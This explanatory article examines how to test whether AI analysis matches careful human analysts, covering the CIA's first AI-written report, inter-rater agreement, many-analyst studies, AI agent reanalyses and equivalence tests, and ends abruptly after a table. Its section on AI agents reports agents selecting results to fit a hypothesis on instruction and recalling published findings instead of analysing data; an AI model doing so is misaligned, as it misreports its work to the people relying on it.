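# Testing whether AI analysis matches what careful human analysts would conclude

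## What does an equivalence claim say?

An equivalence claim is the claim that an AI's analysis reaches the same conclusions careful human analysts would have reached on the same question, such as whether a company can pay its debts, a treatment works, or a foreign army is preparing to move. AI systems now produce such analyses in minutes, and their users often assume this equivalence without stating it. Testing the claim requires obtaining the human conclusions, deciding how close the AI's conclusions must be to count as the same, and finding out who was right where they differ.

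### The CIA's first AI-written report

On 9 April 2026, Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He was speaking in Washington at an event hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis added that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, and that AI "coworkers" would soon help analysts draft key judgments and check drafts against the agency's standards for sound analysis, but "won't do the thinking" for them.

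Accounts differ on how much of the report was the AI's own work. The host's summary, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, called it "AI-assisted". Politico called it "autonomous", which The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* strengthened to "fully autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) made the strongest claim in its headline, but its text said only that the report "may be" the first with no human involvement. The difference matters because an AI-assisted report can present an analyst's conclusions in machine-written prose, which leaves no AI conclusion to compare with a human one.

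Government Executive, Semafor and SCSP don't give the report's topic, name the AI system or say who reviewed the text. They also don't mention any analysts who worked separately on the same question. The agency may have secretly compared the report with such analysts' work, but it has published no evidence of this. None of these accounts reports Ellis claiming that analysts would have reached the same conclusions. In June, the CIA's director, Ratcliffe (2026), promised "smart risks" with new technology and insisted that good intelligence requires human judgment, but he did not mention the report in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*.

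Readers bring the assumption of equivalence to AI analysis themselves. In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as delegation, in which decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" because they cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or watch its missiles themselves. Such readers can seldom check a conclusion directly, and they trust it because of who produced it and how. If an AI produces the conclusion, those reasons for trust still hold only if something like an equivalence claim is true.

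### Fast and slow judgments, and what to compare them with

The claim specifies careful analysts because people's answers change with the time they have. A fast judgment is an answer a person gives within seconds or a few minutes, without research, and a slow judgment is one they give after extended reasoning, research or discussion. Slow judgments can differ from fast ones in kind as well as in quality. When people must wait before deciding whether somebody broke a rule, they rely more on the rule's text. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) bases one of its tests of language models on this finding. Earlier research attributed the shift to the delay, which gives people a chance to suppress a first response driven by morality. An AI that reproduced people's fast judgments in such cases would fail to match some of their slow ones.

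*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested whether a model that reasons for longer is like a person who thinks for longer. The experiment used seven models from four families. It held the questions fixed, paired models that write out their reasoning with close relatives that do not, and varied the amount of reasoning. Psychologists attribute many human biases to fast thinking, which deliberation can override, so if the analogy held, a model's biases should shrink as its reasoning grows. But of the six biases tested, only anchoring (the pull of a number already seen on a later estimate) appeared in the human direction, and four of the other five leaned the opposite way in every model. The test used short judgment calls, which are very different from an intelligence report, but the results are reason enough not to treat a long reasoning trace as a substitute for an analyst's deliberation.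 AI analysis has to be compared with slow judgments that people actually made.

Suppose the CIA wanted to make that comparison for its report. It would give several analysts the same question and source material the AI had. If they write down their conclusions before seeing any AI output on the question, those conclusions are independent judgments. The measured answers of a defined group form a human baseline. The definition of the group is part of the result, because five regional specialists with a week each would form a different baseline from fifty recruits with an hour each. If reviewers then compare the texts, the agency should hide from them which texts came from the AI, a precaution called blinding. Later events may supply the ground truth, which is the correct answer established separately from the judgments being tested. Some questions, such as why a leader made a decision, may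 never have a ground truth and need other methods.

### Four different claims

People who say that an AI "matches" human analysts may mean any of the following:

- It reaches the same conclusion as a typical analyst working alone.
- It reaches the same conclusion as a panel of analysts after they have deliberated.
- It is as accurate as analysts are.
- Graders rate its work as highly as analysts' work.

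An AI can agree with the typical analyst and still disagree with a panel of the same analysts. In an invented case, five analysts separately judge whether a shipping company is a front for a firm under sanctions. Four say no. The fifth notices that the two companies share an address and says yes. When they meet, the fifth shows the others the address, and all five say yes. An AI that answered no would match the typical analyst working alone, while one that answered yes would match the panel.

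An AI can be as accurate as human analysts without agreeing with them. If the analysts get the last two of ten yes-or-no questions wrong and the AI gets the first two wrong, both score 80 percent, but they give the same answer on only six questions. An AI can also agree with the analysts on most cases and still miss the ones that matter. If the analysts correctly classify a hundred factories, four of which secretly make weapons, an AI that answers "no weapons" every time agrees with them on 96 factories but misses all four that make weapons.

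Graders can rate an AI's analysis as highly as an analyst's even when it is less accurate. Suppose they read pairs of memos on whether a government will survive the year, one by an analyst and one by an AI, and give both kinds the same average mark for evidence and clarity. A year later, the analysts prove right in 40 of 50 cases and the AI in 25. Conversely, an AI that returns only probabilities may be as accurate as any analyst and still get poor marks because the graders can see no reasoning. The first case is more worrying. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, that analysts may give them too much weight, and that generative models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. This is a warning rather than a measured result, but if it is right, ratings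 will make an AI look better than a count of correct answers would.

The claims partly depend on one another. An AI that gives the same answer as a particular analyst on every question is exactly as accurate as that analyst and makes the same mistakes. Even a panel of careful analysts can be wrong, so a conclusion that matches theirs perfectly may still be false.

Each claim also needs its own evidence. Showing that an AI agrees with a typical analyst requires independent judgments from several people. Calling an analyst "typical" also assumes that analysts mostly agree with one another, which needs to be checked against data. Showing agreement with a panel requires a panel, showing accuracy requires ground truth, and ratings require graders who do not know whose work they are reading. For all four claims, testers also need to declare an equivalence margin in advance. This is the largest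 difference between AI and human results that they consider too small to matter. Only the two claims about agreement are equivalence claims as defined at the start, and only if the people had time to be careful. Testers often measure accuracy or ratings instead because they are easier to measure.

### An early attempt to predict slow judgments

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), which predates the current generation of AI, gives a measured example of the gap between being right and answering as people would. The researchers wanted algorithms that could predict what a person would conclude after careful thought. For example, a student looking for video lectures would rather have recommendations that match the judgment of someone who had checked the lectures carefully. Clicks and likes record fast judgments, and a lecture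 can look useful at first glance but be full of errors that an hour of checking would expose. The researchers also had a longer-term reason. They argued that building AI to imitate human decisions is a promising route to safe AI only if it imitates deliberate decisions.

The research organisation Ought, a partner in the project, estimated on its page *Predicting Slow Judgments* that a single slow judgment could take five hours, which made it hard to collect enough examples to train an algorithm. The project therefore planned to collect a small number of slow judgments and a large number of fast ones, from which the algorithm would learn when a first guess is a good guide to the considered answer.

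The team designed two tasks. In the Fermi task, named after the physicist's back-of-the-envelope estimates, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another. For instance, they judged whether the driving distance from London to Amsterdam is less than 371 miles. They could calculate but not look anything up. In the Politifact task, people judged whether a statement by a US politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. The fact-checking site PolitiFact supplied the statements and the verdicts used as ground truth. In both tasks, people answered with a probability between 0 (definitely false) and 1 (definitely true).

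Participants answered each question three times. On Fermi questions they had 15 seconds for the fast judgment, another 60 seconds to revise it into a medium one, and another 180 for the slow one. On Politifact statements the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, so a slow judgment took at most eight minutes, and people could stop sooner. The participants were volunteers recruited through social media. The team had first run a pilot with paid online workers, but could not find a payment scheme that rewarded effort without also rewarding people who looked up the Fermi answers. The volunteers gave 18,577 judgments on 2,379 Fermi questions and 7,974 on 1,769 political statements.

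In the formal version of the task, h(q, u, t) is the probability that person u gives to question q at time t, where t is 0 for the fast judgment, 1 for the medium and 2 for the slow. An algorithm produces a prediction ĥ(q, u, t). Its score is the average squared error on slow judgments over T, a set of question-and-person pairs whose slow judgments the researchers kept back from training:

(1/|T|) Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²

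A lower score is better. The target is what a particular person concluded, right or wrong, so the score measures agreement with individuals rather than accuracy.

Evans and colleagues judged the dataset inadequate for its purpose. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped, so an algorithm had little difference to learn. Differences between people were hard to tell from noise, since half the participants answered five questions or fewer. The data could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were all equally good. Questions varied a great deal in difficulty, but each task had fewer than 2,500 of them, too few for the algorithms to learn to recognise a hard one. The results fit this assessment, since one of the two best methods pooled everybody's answers to a question and ignored both its wording and who was answering. On Politifact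 that method's error was 0.123, and it rose only to 0.127 when the researchers hid about 97 percent of the slow judgments in the training data. But answering 50 percent every time scored 0.137, so the small rise is weak evidence that fast judgments can replace slow ones. They recommended that future work use tasks that need more research, where each extra bit of effort gives a slightly better answer, and collect far more data from each person.

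### Why the true answer predicted people badly

To see how much knowing the truth would help, the team added two predictors that had access to it. One always gave the correct answer with full confidence, 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The other gave the average human answer given the truth. On Politifact the errors came out like this:

| Prediction of a person's slow judgment | Squared error |
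|---|---|
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.242 |
| Always 50 percent | 0.137 |
| The average human answer, given the truth | 0.112 |

A predictor that was right about every statement did much worse at matching people's judgments than one that always predicted 0.5. Suppose, as an invented example, that three people give a true statement probabilities of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.2. Predicting 1 for all of them produces squared errors of 0.0025, 0.04 and 0.64, an average of about 0.23. Predicting 0.5 produces an average of about 0.13, and predicting their mean, 0.65, produces 0.105. Nearly all of the error from predicting 1 comes from the one person who was confidently wrong.

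The published figures also show how far the real volunteers were from the truth. If g is the probability a person gave to the correct answer, the truth-teller's error is (1 − g)², the 50 percent predictor's error is (g − 0.5)², and the first minus the second is 0.75 − g. On Politifact this difference was 0.105, so the volunteers on average gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.645. That average would have to exceed 0.75 for full-confidence truth to predict people better than a constant 50 percent. Squared error is the same in both directions, so the truth-teller's error of 0.242 is also the volunteers' own error against the truth. Even with a search engine and up to eight minutes, they did only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent to everything.

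So an AI that was always right would have failed a test of agreement with these people, and to pass, it would have had to copy their errors. Two things qualify this result. First, part of the gap concerns confidence more than conclusions. A predictor that knew the truth but stated it at 0.645 instead of 1 would have had an error of about 0.116, less than half that of the always-right AI. A tester therefore has to decide beforehand whether an analyst's "conclusion" means the verdict alone or also the confidence behind it. Second, the Politifact ground truth was itself a human product, which the researchers describe in a footnote as "an especially slow judgment" by an expert in fact-checking. On that reading, the always-right AI matched careful professionals perfectly and hurried volunteers poorly, as in the shipping-company case, but with real data. The Fermi answers were calculated rather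 than judged, and the errors followed the same order: 0.216 for the truth, 0.138 for 50 percent, and 0.111 for the average answer given the truth.

The study is too old to show what machines can do now. Its algorithms were mostly the kind that recommend films based on other viewers' ratings. The team tried the language models of the day but found them difficult to train on so little data. Ought has since discontinued the web app that collected the answers. But the arithmetic and the difficulty with the human answers don't depend on the algorithms. Even predicting the average answer given the truth left an error of 0.112, most of the error left by always predicting 50 percent. Some statements misled nearly everyone, and people gave different answers to the same statement, so no AI could have matched them all.

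## How far do careful analysts agree with one another?

Haste may explain much of the disagreement among the Politifact volunteers. Professional researchers working for weeks from identical data might agree far more. If they don't, careful analysts may not share a single conclusion for an AI to match. Their disagreement also limits how many of them an AI can agree with. If 70 of 100 analysts say yes and 30 say no, any single answer agrees with at most 70.

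### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two people give the same answer. It makes them look better than they are when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two analysts examine the same 100 factories and decide which ones secretly make weapons:

| | B: weapons | B: no weapons | Total |
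|---|---|---|---|
| A: weapons | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A: no weapons | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 92 factories. But two people who each picked six factories at random would agree almost as often. The chance that both would flag a given factory is 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, and the chance that both would clear it is 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836, which makes 0.8872 in all. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with this chance agreement, p_e:

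κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is low here, despite 92 percent raw agreement, because the analysts flagged ten factories between them and agreed on only two of those. If they had agreed on 46 weapons factories and 46 harmless ones, and split over the other eight as before, raw agreement would still be 92 percent but kappa would be 0.84. The AI that always answers "no weapons" would agree with analyst A on 94 factories, but its kappa would be zero.

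Cohen's kappa compares two people who have judged the same cases. Krippendorff's alpha also works with larger groups, missing answers, and ratings or quantities as well as categories. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, use it to test whether an AI can take one person's place in a panel. The formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. For the factories, D_o is 0.08. To find D_e, pool all 200 verdicts, of which 12 are "weapons", and draw two at random. They differ with probability 2 × 12 × 188 / (200 × 199), or about 0.113, so alpha is also about 0.29. A negative alpha means that people disagree more than chance would make them.

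A tester can learn little from an AI's agreement with analysts without knowing how well the analysts agree with one another. For example, a kappa of 0.29 between an AI and analyst A looks poor on its own, but it is no lower than the kappa between analysts A and B.

### Many teams, one dataset

Since 2018, several projects have asked many research teams to answer the same question from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the records of 2,053 footballers and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned than to light-skinned players. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means a dark-skinned player's odds of a red card are twice as high. The ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction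 and nine did not. An AI that reported such an effect would have agreed with 69 percent of the teams, while two teams picked at random would have agreed only 56 percent of the time. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs nor peers' ratings of their analyses readily explained the differences, so choosing only the best-qualified teams would probably not have produced a single answer.

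In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset* (Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 2020), 70 teams tested nine yes-or-no hypotheses about which brain regions were active during a decision task. No two teams processed the data in the same way. The share of teams answering yes ranged from about 6 percent on some hypotheses to 84 percent on another, according to *The Failure of Blobology*, and was between 20 and 40 percent on several. Results differed even between teams whose intermediate statistical maps of the brain were very similar, which suggests that some of the disagreement arose in the last steps, when teams turned their maps into yes-or-no answers.

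Agreement was higher in *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025), in which 38 teams analysed brain measurements made with near-infrared light. At least 80 percent of the teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the whole group of subjects. The teams agreed less where the earlier literature was weak or inconsistent.

The most thorough of these projects is that of Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. Seventy-three teams, with 161 researchers, used an international survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Some teams drew separate conclusions for the number of immigrants in a country and the rate of arrival, which made 89 conclusions in all:

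- 54 rejected the hypothesis.
- 23 supported it.
- 12 called it untestable with these data.

The organisers catalogued 107 common decisions that teams made, such as which countries to include. These decisions, the researchers' characteristics and the conditions of the study together left 95.2 percent of the variance in numerical results unexplained. Teams also differed in how they interpreted their own results. The share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

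Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one, because the data offered at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support. Immigration might well affect attitudes to housing and to pensions differently. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had set out to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points seem right. A more precise question would probably have reduced the disagreement, but people who commission analysis often ask questions this imprecise.

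These projects may have chosen unusually contentious questions. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) reduced that risk by sampling 100 published studies across disciplines and having at least five analysts independently re-examine one claim from each. Of 504 reanalyses, 74 percent reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite effect. All the analysts assigned to a claim upheld it for only 34 of the 100 claims. Effect sizes agreed with the original less often than conclusions did, with 34 percent of estimates falling within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57 percent within 0.20. The analysts had seen the original papers, which may have pulled their choices toward the published ones, so analysts who had not seen the papers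 might agree less.

### The same data in the hands of many AI agents

Researchers can now repeat these projects at a small fraction of the cost by using AI agents, programs that write and run their own analysis code. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran 150 agents on a decade of stock-market data in about 25 hours for $1,558. The human project they followed took roughly 27 person-years.

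Three studies from 2026 compared agents directly with people. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, returned to the red-card data. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the immigration data, with 20 runs each of the agents Claude Code and Codex. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) compared AI and human reanalyses of published studies. The overall rates were similar:

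| Result | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Red cards: answered yes | 76% of 29 reports | 86% of 100 runs |
| Immigration: hypothesis supported | 8 of 72 teams | Claude Code 2 of 20, Codex 3 of 20 |
| Published studies: effect within 0.20 of the original | 66% | 65% |

Groups with similar rates can still give different answers. In the last row, the AI and the human reanalysts came close to the original equally often, but their effect sizes for the same studies had a correlation of only 0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On red cards, the agents' answers clustered around a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human reports were spread more evenly. The immigration comparison depends on how one counts the human results. The agents look typical against Alizadeh and colleagues' count of 8 of 72 teams in support, but more sceptical than the researchers against Breznau and colleagues'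 count of 23 of 89 conclusions.

The agents also tried a narrower range of methods in some respects. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line, and none used relative changes, whereas 58 percent of the human teams did, though the wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents' choice. Methods also differed between models. To measure market efficiency, 87 percent of the agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet model chose one family of statistics, while every agent on its Opus model chose another. The agents' answers could still be far apart. Asked how trading volume had changed, those that counted dollars typically found growth of 6.1 percent a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 percent. Both answers are correct because the question did not specify the unit.

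An AI's conclusion can also depend heavily on its instructions. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets. Replacing a sceptical prompt with one that strongly encouraged the agent to find support for the hypothesis raised the share of favourable verdicts by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, even among analyses that passed an AI auditor's check. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select results that fitted the hypothesis, its share of favourable verdicts rose from 10 to 90 percent, while its estimates barely changed. A test therefore needs to define the AI's conclusion as carefully as the analysts' conclusion, including the model, the prompt and the number of runs.

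The red-card results deserve less weight than the others because they are famous. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found some agents recalling the published findings instead of analysing the data. AI agents also do not always vary less than people. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) found that human experts performed better on average, and varied less, than a leading language model on a data-analysis task that required writing code.

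### Noise and shared bias

Organisations can measure disagreement among their staff with a noise audit, which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe in *Noise* (2021). Several professionals independently judge the same realistic cases, and the auditors measure how far apart the answers are. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters' premiums for the same customer to differ by about 10 percent. The median difference was 55 percent, equivalent to one underwriter quoting $10,000 and the other $17,600.

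Kahneman and colleagues use "noise" for unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same, and "bias" for error that the judgments share on average. With squared error, the two add up exactly:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose five analysts estimate that a country has 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 missiles, and the true number is 100. Their average is 110, so the squared bias is 100. The squared noise, which is the average squared distance of their estimates from 110, is 200, so their mean squared error is 300. A system that answered 110 would have a squared error of only 100, although it would match just one of the five analysts and keep all of their shared bias. A noise audit can measure the spread of the estimates without knowing the true number of missiles, but it cannot show that analysts who agree are right, because measuring their bias requires the true number.

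Researchers disagree about how much of the variation between research teams' results is noise. Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between researchers' attitudes and their results. But according to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), a reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau found a strong link between teams' estimates and their stance on immigration policy. If the reanalysis is right, part of the spread comes from opposing biases, and the average across teams depends on who signed up.

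AI agents can show the same pattern when prompted to. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents opposing prior beliefs and got different, often opposing conclusions from the same data. *Inference after coding agents* repeated the immigration test, and 13 of 18 agents with an anti-immigration persona found a significant negative effect, while 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration persona found a significant positive one. But Alizadeh and colleagues saw no detectable shift in estimates when they gave their agents an anti-immigration belief. The models or the wording of the prompts may explain the difference.

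Without such prompting, runs of a single model may vary little but share a large bias. If 50 runs all use the same questionable method, their agreement is more like one analyst repeating an opinion 50 times than 50 analysts agreeing.

### Goldberg's models of judges

Removing noise can make a system more accurate than the person it imitates. Lewis Goldberg showed this in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). In his data, 29 clinicians had judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, based on each patient's eleven scores on a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that added up the scores using fixed weights, chosen to best reproduce that clinician's own judgments. The clinicians' judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas.

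Even this small gain is surprising, because Goldberg fitted the formulas only to the clinicians' judgments and never to the true diagnoses. The usual explanation is that a formula always weighs the same scores the same way, while a tired or distracted clinician may weigh them differently from one day to the next. This fits earlier research, reviewed by He and colleagues, which found that simple weighted sums describe human judgments quite well and that people apply their own weights inconsistently.

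Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan, in *Linear Models in Decision Making* (1974), showed that the clinicians' formulas depended little on each clinician's particular expertise. On the same patients, a formula that weighted all the scores equally reached 0.34. One fitted to the true diagnoses reached 0.46, so the clinicians' formulas also contained mistaken ideas about which scores mattered.

A system tested for equivalence with human analysts can disagree with individual analysts because it has removed their noise. An analyst might answer yes-or-no questions by a sound rule but depart from it at random in 10 percent of cases. A system that always followed the rule would disagree with the analyst in about 10 percent of cases. If the analyst judged the same cases again without remembering the first answers, the two sets of answers would differ in about 18 percent of cases. A test that required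 near-perfect agreement would fail the system even though it is more reliable than the analyst. But an AI that makes errors in 10 percent of cases can produce the same disagreement rate, and telling the two systems apart requires ground truth or a close study of the disputed cases.

### Does discussion bring analysts closer to the truth?

If individual analysts' judgments are noisy, one remedy is to have the analysts discuss the case and use the panel's conclusion as the human baseline. Discussion helps when one person knows something the others don't, as with the shared address in the shipping-company case, but it can also produce agreement without any new information.

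Research teams have often still disagreed after discussing one another's work. The red-card teams evaluated one another's methods before their final analyses, and their results still ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. In the immigration project, all the teams joined online deliberations after running their main analyses and could revise their models after seeing everyone's results. Breznau and colleagues report that no team chose to do so, although some corrected coding mistakes that the organisers had found.

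Experiments with simpler questions show that people who share their answers can move closer to agreement with or without becoming more accurate. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions about Switzerland and let some of them see the others' estimates between rounds. The estimates moved closer together and the students grew more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked more than 5,000 people to answer questions alone, then had some of them discuss the questions in groups of five. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual first answers. The results may differ because the groups could exchange reasons, while the students saw only numbers.

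AI agents can converge by imitation, which is less useful than being persuaded by evidence. When Gao and Xiao's agents received written reviews from other agents, 42 percent changed their choice of measure, but the spread of estimates hardly changed. After the agents then saw the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80 to 99 percent among those that converged on the same kind of measure, largely through imitation. On trading volume, 87 percent of those that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If a panel of people or agents supplies the conclusion that an AI has to match, the tester also needs the members' first answers, because the final agreement looks the same whether they were persuaded by evidence or copied one another.

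## Which statistical test would show equivalence?

Because analysts disagree with one another, a fair test can require only that an AI agree with them about as often as they agree among themselves. Suppose two analysts agree on 82 percent of questions, while the AI and an analyst agree on 79 percent. The AI is 3 points behind, and the standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample of questions to another, is 2.5 points.

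An ordinary significance test assumes that the true gap is zero. If it were, chance would produce a gap of at least 3 points in either direction about 23 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.23). Researchers usually call a difference significant only if this figure is below 5 percent, so the tester would report "no significant difference". That result doesn't show that the AI and the analysts are the same, though many readers would take it that way. The data fit a true gap of 6 points as well as they fit a true gap of zero, because both are 3 points from the observed gap.

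This mistake also makes weak tests more likely to appear to show equivalence. If the tester had asked so few questions that the standard error was 10 points, even a 15-point gap would not have been significant (p ≈ 0.13).

### Two one-sided tests

The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) starts from the opposite assumption, that the AI and the analysts differ by at least the equivalence margin. The tester then needs evidence to reject it. If d is the observed difference, SE its standard error and δ the margin, the two test statistics are

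t_lower = (d + δ) / SE and t_upper = (d − δ) / SE

The first tests whether the AI could be lower than the analysts by δ or more, and the second whether it could be higher by δ or more. With a large sample, the tester can declare equivalence at the 5 percent level if t_lower is above 1.645 and t_upper is below −1.645. For the example, where d is −3:

| Margin | t_lower | t_upper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
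| 10 points | 2.8 | −5.2 | Equivalent |
| 5 points | 0.8 | −3.2 | Equivalence not shown |

The 90 percent confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, gives the same answer. It shows equivalence if it lies entirely between −δ and +δ. Here it runs from −7.1 to +1.1, so it shows equivalence for a margin of 10 points but not for 5.

If the AI fails the test with a 5-point margin, the tester has too little evidence to rule out a difference of 5 points, but the true difference may still be smaller. If the gap stayed at 3 points, the standard error would have to fall to about 1.2 for the AI to pass, which would take more than four times as many questions. With enough questions, the AI's results can be equivalent to the analysts' despite a statistically significant difference. A gap of 1 point with a standard error of 0.25 is highly significant, but its interval, from −1.4 to −0.6, lies well inside a 5-point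 margin.

A non-inferiority test uses only the first of the two tests. The AI passes if the lower end of the interval is above −δ, however high the upper end is. In this example the verdicts are the same under both methods. They differ only when the AI does better than people.

### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on how the analysis will be used. A 10-point margin allows up to 100 additional disagreements per 1,000 comparisons, which may be acceptable for sorting news reports by topic but not for deciding which factories to inspect. Every disagreement also counts equally toward the margin, so an AI could stay within it and still miss every weapons factory, as in the earlier example.

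Some researchers use fixed conventions instead. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives typical margins of 0.01 for answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and 0.05 for standardized effects. Such conventions make it harder to pick a convenient margin, but they don't account for how serious the consequences of a disagreement would be.

The easiest way to abuse an equivalence test is to choose the margin after seeing the data. In the example above, a tester who had already calculated the interval could set the margin at 8 points and claim equivalence, even though the test would have failed with a margin of 7. Small losses can also add up. If a tester compares each new model with the previous one instead of with people, and allows a 5-point loss each time, three successive models could all pass while agreement with analysts falls by almost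 15 points.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Three recent procedures apply these ideas to AI. They are designed for annotators, who label items such as reviews or medical images, but a tester could also use them with analysts who answer a fixed list of questions.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the AI with one person at a time and use everyone else as the standard:

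1. Set aside one analyst, j.
2. For each question, calculate the share of the remaining analysts who gave the same answer as the AI, and the share who gave the same answer as analyst j.
3. Give the AI a point if its share is at least as high as the analyst's, and give the analyst a point if theirs is at least as high as the AI's. Both get a point when they tie.
4. Let ρ_AI and ρ_j be the proportions of questions on which each got a point. Test whether ρ_AI is greater than ρ_j − ε, where ε is the margin.
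5. Repeat this for every analyst, correcting for the number of tests. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The test in step 4 is a non-inferiority test. With n questions, its statistic is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where d̄ is ρ_j − ρ_AI and s is the standard deviation of the difference in points from question to question. The AI wins when t is far enough below zero.

Suppose the AI and an analyst tie on 80 of 100 questions, the AI is closer to the other analysts on 8, and the analyst is closer on 12. Then ρ_AI is 0.88, ρ_j is 0.92, and the standard error of their difference is about 0.045. The AI wins with a margin of 0.2 (t = −3.6) but not with a margin of 0.1 (t = −1.3).

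Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers, and 0.1 for crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay. They reason that experts are more reliable and cost more, so replacing them saves more money. If the AI had the same results against every analyst in the example, it would pass if they were experts and fail if they were crowd workers. Basing the margin partly on cost makes sense for someone deciding whether to hire another annotator, but it is a weakness for an equivalence claim because an analyst's cost doesn't affect whether the AI reaches the same conclusions.

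Whether a model passes depends largely on the margin. Calderon and colleagues tested four models on ten datasets with different margins. Every model passed on almost every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and failed on all but one dataset when it was below 0.05.

The test can also favor an AI that gives the most common answer. In one dataset, experts rated news summaries for consistency with the original articles, and 89 percent of the majority ratings were the top mark. An AI that gave every summary the top mark would tie so often that it would pass. To prevent this, Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting items with rarer answers more heavily.

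In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated only ten pairs of items, too few for a separate test against each person. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the procedure to scoring student answers. At least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of the 103 scoring criteria, but only 2,423 of all 5,787 combinations did. The study presents the 90 as an upper bound. With about 56 combinations per criterion, some may have passed by chance, so a tester who picks the best combination should test it again on new items.

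### The Statistical Turing Test

He and colleagues named their procedure after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human in conversation. Their test checks whether an AI can replace one member of a group without changing how much the group agrees:

1. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people.
2. Replace each person in turn with the AI, and calculate alpha for each of the mixed groups.
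3. Repeat both steps on many random samples of the items, drawn with replacement. Use the same sample for the human group and the mixed groups each time.
4. Use TOST to test whether the average alpha of the mixed groups is equivalent to that of the human group.

The margin comes from the difference between two separate groups of people, a and b, who judged the same items:

margin = (α_a − α_b) × fraction

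The tester chooses the fraction, for example 0.5 or 0.8. This ties the margin to real differences between people, but if the two human groups happen to have the same alpha, the margin is zero and no AI can pass.

He and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. One dataset, MovieLens, contained people's ratings of films. The other contained crowd workers' ratings of how truthful statements on PolitiFact were. They used 100 items from each, with two groups of 19 people for the films and two of 43 for the statements. TOST produces two p-values, and the larger one must be below 0.05 for the AI to pass. As a check, they also replaced people with random answers:

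| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by AI | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random answers | 0.164 | 0.090 |
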